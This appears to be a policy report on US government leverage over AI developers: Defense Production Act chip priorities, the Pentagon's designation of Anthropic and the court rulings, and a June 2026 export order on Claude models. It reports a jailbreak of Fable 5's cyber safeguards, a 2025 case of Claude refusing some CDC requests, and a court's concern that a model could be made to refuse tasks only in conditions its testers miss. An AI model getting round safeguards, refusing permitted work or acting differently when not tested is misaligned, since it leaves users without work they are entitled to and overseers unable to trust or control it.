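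The US government took no board seat with its stake in Intel and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Even full control of Intel would not let officials cut off a frontier developer's supply of AI chips today, since few developers train on Intel's. The stake would matter more if Intel became a major manufacturer of other companies' chips and had to decide whose orders to fill first.

A Senate defence panel has since tried to regulate such investments by proposing an oversight board, briefings to Congress and limits on the Pentagon's stakes in private companies, Williams reported in June 2026 (*NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). The Intel agreement was with the Commerce Department, so rules for the Pentagon might not apply to it.

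### Priority for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act would have required companies seeking a licence to export advanced chips to China or another country of concern to certify that they had offered the chips to American buyers first and had no backlog of American orders. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of that year's defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version in December. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) did not list it among the chip bills that could be included in this year's defence bill.

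Nvidia objected that the bill could let private Americans "review and overturn licensing and foreign policy decisions". Amazon and Microsoft, which both stood to get chips sooner, supported it. The bill would have offered some protection to a developer out of favour with the government, because it gave priority to American buyers as a group and, unlike the Defense Production Act, did not let officials choose among them.

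### Could Nvidia refuse one developer?

Nvidia already decides which customers wait when chips are short. Competition authorities in the United States, the European Union, Britain, China and South Korea have asked how it allocates supply. In August 2026 Nvidia still reported "certain supply constraints", although it had raised its supply and capacity commitments from $119 billion to $279 billion in three months. If officials persuaded Nvidia to delay a developer's order, the developer could easily attribute the delay to the general shortage.

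But developers get many of their chips through cloud providers. Hyperscalers accounted for 55 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in that quarter. Nvidia also estimated that one unnamed AI company contributed a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue by renting computing power from its customers. Nvidia does not physically control the chips it has sold, so it would need the cloud providers to promise not to rent them to the developer. Officials might then find it simpler to approach the cloud providers directly.

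Nvidia would also have financial reasons to resist. It has agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a planned campus in Ohio, up to $105 billion. If Nvidia cut off OpenAI's chip supply and OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia might have to take over the leases.

### How the Defense Production Act works

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president put some orders ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities. GAO's *Defense Production Act*, a report by Congress's audit office, explains that both powers apply to companies in the United States and must serve the national defence. The Commerce Department administers these powers for industrial goods.

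A rated order carries a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that the supplier must comply. The federal procurement rules in *Priorities and Allocations* set out two levels. A "DO" order takes priority over any ordinary order, and a "DX" order takes priority over both. The supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order.

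A company that receives a rated order has few grounds for refusing it. It may turn away a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale, or an order for something it doesn't supply. But it must fill a rated order even if it has promised the goods to other customers, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019). If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest one it can.

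The supplier then rearranges its work, but only as much as it needs to meet the delivery date. Under the rule on *Preferential scheduling*, it may have to divert finished goods meant for an ordinary customer. Under eCFR's *Extension of priority ratings*, it must also use rated orders to buy the parts it needs, which extends the priority to its own suppliers. A rated order has no legal force abroad. It binds Nvidia but not TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so it might only redistribute chips that Nvidia was going to receive anyway.

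Suppose a chipmaker expects to finish 100,000 chips in a quarter. It has promised 40,000 to cloud providers that serve one developer and 60,000 to everyone else. The Pentagon then places a rated order for 30,000, due that quarter, which leaves 70,000 for ordinary customers. If the chipmaker spreads the shortage evenly, the developer's cloud providers get 28,000. If it takes all 30,000 chips from their share, they get 10,000.

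The order doesn't mention the developer or specify which ordinary customers to displace, so the chipmaker has to choose, and an official could suggest a choice by telephone. The Act protects a supplier from damages for complying with a rated order, so a displaced customer would find it hard to sue. A supplier that wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

A contract between two private companies can carry a priority rating, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024). Officials could therefore give priority to a rival developer's chip order if the chips were for defence work. They could also add a rating to an order the rival had already placed. From that date, the order would move ahead of unrated ones.

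### Allocation orders

The allocation power comes closer to naming a target. The rules in eCFR's *Allocation Actions* allow three kinds of order:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve goods or capacity for rated orders it has yet to receive.
- A directive tells a company to take or avoid certain actions. It can stop production of an item, prohibit a use of certain materials or divert them to another use.
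- An allotment sets the most that a company may use for a particular purpose.

The government could in principle use a directive to make a chipmaker divert a shipment from a particular data centre. The terms "services" and "facilities" are also broad enough that the government might try to allocate time in a cloud provider's data centres.

The Commerce Department may issue an allocation order only if rated orders cannot meet defence needs, or if using them would cause a severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. It must first write a plan that describes the problem, lists the affected sources, sets dates and estimates the harm to civilian buyers. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the Secretary must also find in writing that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and the president must approve the finding.

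The rules also provide that no one should have to give up a "disproportionate share of the civilian market". This mainly protects suppliers from unequal treatment. A developer that lost its chips might cite it, but would probably do better to argue that the order had no real defence purpose. The developer could challenge the written plan, but a rated order for someone else's chips would give it nothing to challenge, so officials who wanted to hurt a developer quietly would have good reason to prefer the rated order.

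### What governments have done with the Act

The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of rated orders a year, mostly for routine military supplies. These orders can delay other customers' products, as happened during the pandemic. In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics announced a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for an eye disease, because the manufacturer, Catalent, had cancelled production slots to make room for COVID-19 vaccines under government orders. Patients waited for months, even though the government had not objected to Horizon or its drug.

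Allocation is much rarer. In April 2020 the government used it to keep masks and gloves in the country. In 2021 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asked chipmakers and their customers for data about a chip shortage and warned that she could make the request compulsory. Many companies answered, so she did not have to compel them.

President Trump has invoked the Defense Production Act for several purposes in 2026. A June 11 memorandum found a possible "direct threat to the national defense" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). That phrase comes from the part of the Act on voluntary agreements between companies, which is separate from the power to prioritise orders. In October he used the Act to raise oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). Grabow (2026),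 in *The Defense Production Act*, criticised presidents of both parties for stretching the meaning of national defence to subsidise favoured industries.

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic itself. No rated order or allocation order is publicly known to have taken AI chips from a commercial developer. The Act probably permits a rated order that would do so fairly easily, and the Tepezza shortage shows that rated orders can divert supply from a commercial customer.

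### How fast a chip cutoff works

Installed chips keep working, so the damage comes from growth that does not happen. Suppose a developer needs to double its compute every ten months and its deliveries stop completely. After *t* months, the share of its needs that it can meet is:

share = 2^(−*t*/10)

| Months without new chips | Compute needed (start = 1) | Share the developer has |
|---|---|---|
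| 0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 71% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 15 | 2.8 | 35% |
| 20 | 4.0 | 25% |

Research would shrink first. If serving users takes a third of the compute the developer needs, close to the share of spending Anthropic devoted to it in early 2026, two thirds is left for research and training. After ten months the developer has half the compute it needs. Serving users leaves a sixth of what it needs, or a quarter of what it had planned for research. After about sixteen months it can no longer serve all its users, even if it stops all research.

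A rated order is more likely to delay chips than to stop them. If every delivery arrives three months late, the developer has about 81 percent of what it needs while the delay lasts. That could put it behind a rival in a close race, but its customers might never notice.

Better algorithms would partly offset the developer's shortage of chips. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the same chips could do about 4.5 times as much useful work after ten months. The developer's models would keep improving, but it would still fall behind competitors with similar methods and more chips.

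A chip cutoff takes effect slowly, which gives a developer time to go to court, find another supplier or negotiate. The developer could do none of these in the hours a cloud cutoff takes. The slow pace also makes a chip cutoff a poor tool for officials who believe a model already in use is dangerous.

### Chips from Google and Amazon

A developer can protect itself by using several kinds of chip. Suppose it gets a third of its new chips from each of Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and Nvidia's deliveries stop while the other two continue as planned. The developer would have 83 percent of what it needs after ten months and 75 percent after twenty, compared with 50 and 25 percent if all deliveries stopped. Other customers short of Nvidia chips would also turn to Google and Amazon, so the developer could not count on buying extra from them.

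A developer that moves work from Nvidia chips to Amazon's Trainium chips depends less on Nvidia, which can slow its growth over months, but more on Amazon, which can cut it off within hours. Nearly every large cloud rents out Nvidia chips, so a developer whose programs run on them can switch providers with relatively little rewriting. Amazon offers Trainium only in its own cloud.

Developers that used Google's chips used to have to depend on its cloud. A developer avoids some of this dependence if it can install the chips in a building it controls, as Anthropic may be able to do through its deal with Broadcom.

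The US government can still press a developer that makes any of these choices, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Broadcom all have to accept rated orders. TSMC makes the main AI chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so a shortage at its factories could affect all three at once.

### Chinese pressure on the buyers

The Chinese government has mostly put pressure on chipmakers' customers. Nvidia told investors that the government had encouraged customers to buy from Chinese chipmakers and discouraged them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data-centre chips, including those designed to comply with American export rules. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering one such chip.

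State advice about which chips to buy set back DeepSeek's work, even though nobody had cut off its supply. According to the *Financial Times* in August 2025, officials encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems, went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips only for inference. The model came out later than planned.

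Beijing has also pressed Nvidia directly. In September 2025, Chinese antitrust officials made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them weaker chips, as American law required. They said this broke the conditions on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company.

China now has less leverage over Nvidia, which assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China when it forecast sales of about $108 billion for the quarter to October 2026. Beijing's control over Chinese developers is probably growing, because those that give up Nvidia chips must rely on scarce domestic ones. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that the government had begun to intervene in how SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, distributed its output, giving priority to Huawei.

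## The ban on military contractors dealing with Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could also do business with Anthropic. Read literally, his order made Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. None of the four is known to have dropped Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised the order, and a federal judge struck it down in August. A narrower measure still keeps Anthropic's Claude models out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work on those systems.

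### The disagreement over weapons and surveillance

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they also had their own version, Claude Gov, which they accessed through Anthropic's partners. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

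The Pentagon raised no security concern about these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

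Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave practical reasons for keeping its restrictions on Claude's use. The company did not think Claude could run lethal autonomous weapons reliably, and a mistake could be very grave. It also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

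The Pentagon objected that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The government's lawyers also cited a 2025 episode in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a problem Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix.

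Some outsiders thought these concerns had substance. An analysis in Lawfare accepted that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues" but called the government's response unlawful. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) stressed the "operational uncertainty" that follows when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump.

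Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with any federal agency or with anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Hegseth might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied both that Claude was a danger to the military and that it was essential. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

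### The President's ban, Hegseth's order and the designations

President Trump acted first. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, he posted an instruction for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. Several agencies blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury and others followed within a week. This ban hurt Anthropic directly because the government was its customer.

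A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted an order on the social network X that applied to private companies. Effective immediately, no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". This was a secondary boycott. In the same post, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

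The formal designations followed in letters dated March 3, which Anthropic received the next day. They relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10, first enacted in the defence bill for 2011, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence work or commanding troops, if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives agencies a similar power over a wider range of information technology and refers to "any person" rather than an adversary.

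On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days and to write the restriction into current and future contracts. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the FASCSA determination itself until March 19. By then it had already sued twice. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, hears challenges under FASCSA, so Anthropic took its other claims to a trial court in California.

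Hegseth's order went much further than the designations meant to carry it out, neither of which barred contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Just Security, a law and policy site, explained that Section 3252 covers purchases for a small set of highly sensitive systems and "is not a sanctions authority".

### Why the order covered Anthropic's suppliers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and Nvidia's chips reach the military through other contractors. All four also do business with Anthropic. The three cloud companies rent it servers or resell its models, some of those servers use Nvidia's chips, and several of the four have invested in it. The ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic covers all of these dealings.

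If the hyperscalers had obeyed, Anthropic could within hours have lost the servers that answer its users' requests, along with most of the capacity it needed to train new models. The Pentagon would have lost Claude too, because it reached Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners. Hegseth's post required Anthropic to continue serving the military for six months, which it could hardly have done if the hyperscalers had followed the rest of the post.

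Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) compared Hegseth's order with the "Huawei ban", a 2018 law that forbids government contractors from using certain telecommunications equipment, even in their private business. That law restricts only the use of the equipment, whereas Hegseth banned all commercial dealings with a company. The law firm also noted that Congress had explicitly authorised the Huawei ban, and it found no comparable precedent that clearly supported Hegseth's order.

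Contractors still had reason to worry. The Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its suppliers, so it could punish a company that kept dealing with Anthropic by giving the next contract to someone else. The company might never learn why it lost the contract.

### What the suppliers did

The large cloud providers treated the narrower designation as binding instead of Hegseth's order, which they did not openly defy. This allowed them to keep both Anthropic and the Pentagon as customers. In early March, after the designation letters had arrived, Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that it could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon. Google and Amazon also said their customers could keep using Claude for work outside defence.

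Trade associations made most of the public arguments. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon and Nvidia, wrote to Hegseth in early March expressing concern about using a supply chain designation in a contract dispute. It later joined three other associations in a brief supporting Anthropic, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Microsoft filed its own brief in the California case.

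Former military leaders, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity also supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists only one outside brief for the government, from Thayer. Companies could support Anthropic through an association, with little risk that the Pentagon would single them out.

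Many companies with less invested in Anthropic reacted differently. Defence contractors that had built Claude into their products began to review their reliance on it, and many looked for ways to stop using it. Several law firms advised clients that it might be best to reconsider their ties with Anthropic. One of Anthropic's partners, which had a multi-million-dollar annual contract with the company, replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The FDA is a civilian agency, so the partner may have been responding to the President's ban rather than to Hegseth's order.

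### Measured and claimed losses

The documented losses are small compared with those Anthropic predicted. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the government's measures, and investors raised similar concerns. Trade associations told the California court that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", but the judgment gives no total for the business Anthropic lost.

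Anthropic's larger figures are forecasts. It estimated in a declaration that the full set of measures would cut revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". The government offered no estimate of its own, but argued that Anthropic could not have suffered much because its revenue had grown in the spring. The judge gave this argument little weight because the growth came after she issued her preliminary injunction.

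The forecast probably assumed that the large cloud providers would keep supplying Anthropic. A company without servers would lose almost all its revenue, not just its government-related business. Nobody has published an estimate of what Hegseth's order would have cost if Amazon, Google and Microsoft had followed it exactly as written.

### The March injunction and the August judgment

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin blocked the President's ban, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation on March 26. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred officials from enforcing these measures or issuing any guidance to carry them out. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. The injunction took effect a week later. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency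 stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled in the other case.

On August 27 Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on every claim except the one that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also dismissed parts of the case against agencies that had taken no final action.

Hegseth's order was the easiest of the measures to strike down. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer refused to agree to an injunction against it and said the Pentagon would "take action as needed". By the summer, the government had conceded that the order had no statutory basis. It asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he lacked the authority to order it.

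A court can normally review an agency's action only if it is final, which means that the agency has finished deciding and that legal consequences follow. Lin held that Hegseth's post met both conditions. As head of the department, he had announced a rule without qualification, effective immediately, and had never withdrawn it. Until the injunction, any company that dealt with both Anthropic and the Pentagon was violating it. Lin added that if an order escaped review because the official had no power to issue it, courts could never strike down the orders that most clearly broke the law.

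The government defended the Section 3252 designation much harder. In a four-page memorandum, the only detailed justification for the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not do this, because the finished model it hands over does not change by itself and Anthropic has no access to it afterwards. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and decides when to install it.

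Lin also found that the designation violated the First Amendment because it was retaliation for speech. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had rejected its terms in private. Lin did not believe this, because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for about two years and threatened a designation only after the dispute became public. She cited *Vullo*, the Supreme Court's ruling on the NRA's insurers, to reject the argument that a contract dispute involves no speech.

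The officials' conduct also undermined their claim to fear Anthropic. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. A government that expected sabotage would probably have kept the model away from its intelligence agencies.

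Lin also found procedural faults. Section 3252 requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to Congress contained no such explanation. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

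The FASCSA designation had stayed in force throughout. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it, contrasting a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military technology during an active conflict. On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent it from doing national security work that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also held that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk did not violate the Constitution.

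The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". FASCSA defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or control its use. Anthropic argued that the whole list describes hostile acts. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". It held that Anthropic's actions matter regardless of its reasons. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.

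Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding from the statute's wording and legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

The majority's concern is plausible, because a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and the Pentagon's tests might miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual conditions. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon could have avoided the problem by buying from someone else. Henderson's objection also applies well beyond AI developers. If Microsoft enforced its terms on mass surveillance against the Pentagon, as it did against the Israeli military in 2025, the majority's reading might allow the government to designate Microsoft.

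The two courts applied different statutes, so both rulings can stand, but their constitutional reasoning is harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that officials had used national security as a pretext to punish a critic, while the D.C. Circuit deferred to the same officials' judgement of the risk. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* noted that other contractors might become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

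On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to the rehearing. Morse found that in three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

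### What contractors may do now

Hegseth's order no longer binds anyone, and the President's ban no longer binds the agencies covered by Lin's judgment. The FASCSA designation binds contractors, but only in their work for the Pentagon.

| Contractor's activity | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Supplying Claude to the Pentagon, or using it in defence work that the designation covers | Forbidden |
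| Using Claude in business unrelated to the Pentagon | Allowed |
| Renting servers or selling chips to Anthropic, or investing in it | Allowed |
| Reselling Claude to private customers | Allowed |
| Supplying Claude to a civilian agency | Allowed, if the agency chooses to buy it |

The government acknowledged in court that the designation does not bar commercial use of Anthropic's products outside covered defence work, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported in July. But contractors may still have to check whether they use Claude on affected contracts, report any use and deal with the risk. By July they were receiving requests to certify their position, and the requests differed so much that Mayer Brown told clients to read each one separately.

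A contractor that uses Claude throughout its business may struggle to keep it out of its defence work. For example, an engineer might use it to write software that the company sells to both the Pentagon and private customers. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that did so would voluntarily do much of what Hegseth had no power to order.

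### What limited the damage

In the first weeks, the law protected Anthropic's compute through its suppliers' lawyers, who could see that neither statute supported a ban on unrelated business and could advise their companies to keep serving Anthropic without much fear of a penalty. The courts acted too late to explain why Anthropic kept its compute in that period, because Lin's injunction came 27 days after Hegseth's order and a hyperscaler could have cut off the company's servers in a few hours. Microsoft had no such freedom when sanctions applied to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, because those sanctions rested on a clear legal order.

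The suppliers' interests mattered at least as much. Smaller contractors could read the same statutes, yet many began looking for ways to leave Anthropic. Most of them could switch to another model at modest cost, while Amazon and Google would have harmed their own investments and lost one of their largest customers for compute. The Pentagon also cannot easily replace the hyperscalers, which gives them more protection than a small contractor that depends on one defence contract.

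Hegseth's order set out no procedure, no penalty and no definition of "commercial activity". This vagueness made it easier for large suppliers to treat the formal letters as the real rule, but it gave customers without specialist lawyers a reason to avoid Anthropic. Many of the hundred or more customers that contacted the company were confused about what they were allowed to do. A clearer order limited to defence work might have frightened fewer of them.

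The government's own need for Claude also helped Anthropic. Officials were still negotiating with the company when the designation letters arrived, and they wanted its models during the phase-out and after, so they had little to gain from making Amazon or Google switch off the servers.

The suppliers' interests seem to best explain why Anthropic kept its compute, and the order's weak legal basis let them act on those interests safely. If Congress had passed the ban, as it passed the restrictions on Huawei's equipment and on TikTok, the hyperscalers would have found it much harder to resist, even with the same reasons for doing so. Hegseth also never carried out the threat. No supplier is known to have lost a Pentagon contract for dealing with Anthropic, so it is uncertain how long the hyperscalers would have kept supplying it if one had.

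## Amazon's warning and the June 2026 export order on Claude

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Amazon had reportedly told officials the day before that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable returned on July 1. Amazon supplied information, but the government gave its order directly to Anthropic, and nobody has reported that officials threatened Amazon.

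### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5, which anyone could buy, has safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the company's models to find and repair flaws in important software. Amazon was one of the first members. It also began reselling Fable 5 on the day of its release, on both Bedrock and the Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026).

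A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government had heard about the planned release several times and had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had also spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. But Wheatley (2026) reported in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* that a member of the British institute said on release day that it had made substantial progress towards one.

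Amazon's researchers found their own way past the safeguards within two days of the release, and the company promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what happened next, based on accounts from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and added that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other developers' models.

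At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' unnamed sources. Their names are not public. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross responded by calling a meeting at the White House, The Decoder reported.

According to an unnamed source at Anthropic, officials phoned the company at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which they did not explain. The company left the models running. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

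### How a ban on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

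The letter expressly included deemed exports, so if Anthropic let a Canadian in Boston ask Fable a question, that would count as exporting the model, just as if the question had come from Toronto. The same applied to its own foreign engineers in San Francisco. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher who follows technology controls, complained in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) that the order stopped even Canadian and British staff from doing research.

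Anthropic already blocked users in China by location, but location could not identify foreigners inside the United States. Checking passports would not have worked either, because US export rules don't treat foreign citizens with permanent residence as foreign persons. A business customer might also have thousands of employees using one account. The order took effect at once, and every mistake could have been a violation, so the only safe course that evening was to block Americans as well.

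The legal basis was new in several ways, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Biden administration's diffusion rule had controlled the weights of some models, whereas Lutnick's letter controlled the models themselves. The letter also treated use over the internet as an export, although BIS, the department's export-control bureau, had said in three published opinions since 2009 that remote use of software was not an export. Finally, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to justify a worldwide ban. But the law firm accepted that the reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about those users.

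Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the public notice and interagency process that the statute sets out for controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, S&P Global reported. BIS issued the order as a private "is-informed" letter, the same kind it had used to restrict Nvidia's chips.

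### Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft

People who used the two models through a cloud provider also lost access. AWS told customers in a notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". The notice mentioned the government's order to Anthropic but no order to AWS. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

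Google and Microsoft customers were in the same position, since Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to restore Fable on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as AWS. No separate order to any of the three providers is public. Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the providers appear to have taken any necessary action at Anthropic's request.

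How much a cloud provider had to do depended on who ran the model. Anthropic needed AWS's help to shut off Claude on Bedrock but could have stopped the Foundry service without Microsoft. Buying Claude from two clouds in case one failed didn't help businesses, because the order applied to the model wherever it ran.

### What the White House, Anthropic and Amazon said

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported a jailbreak, that Amodei had refused either to fix it or to withdraw Fable, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly". He denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. His post, which appears in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had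 been jailbroken* (2026), introduced all this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least part of his account was second-hand.

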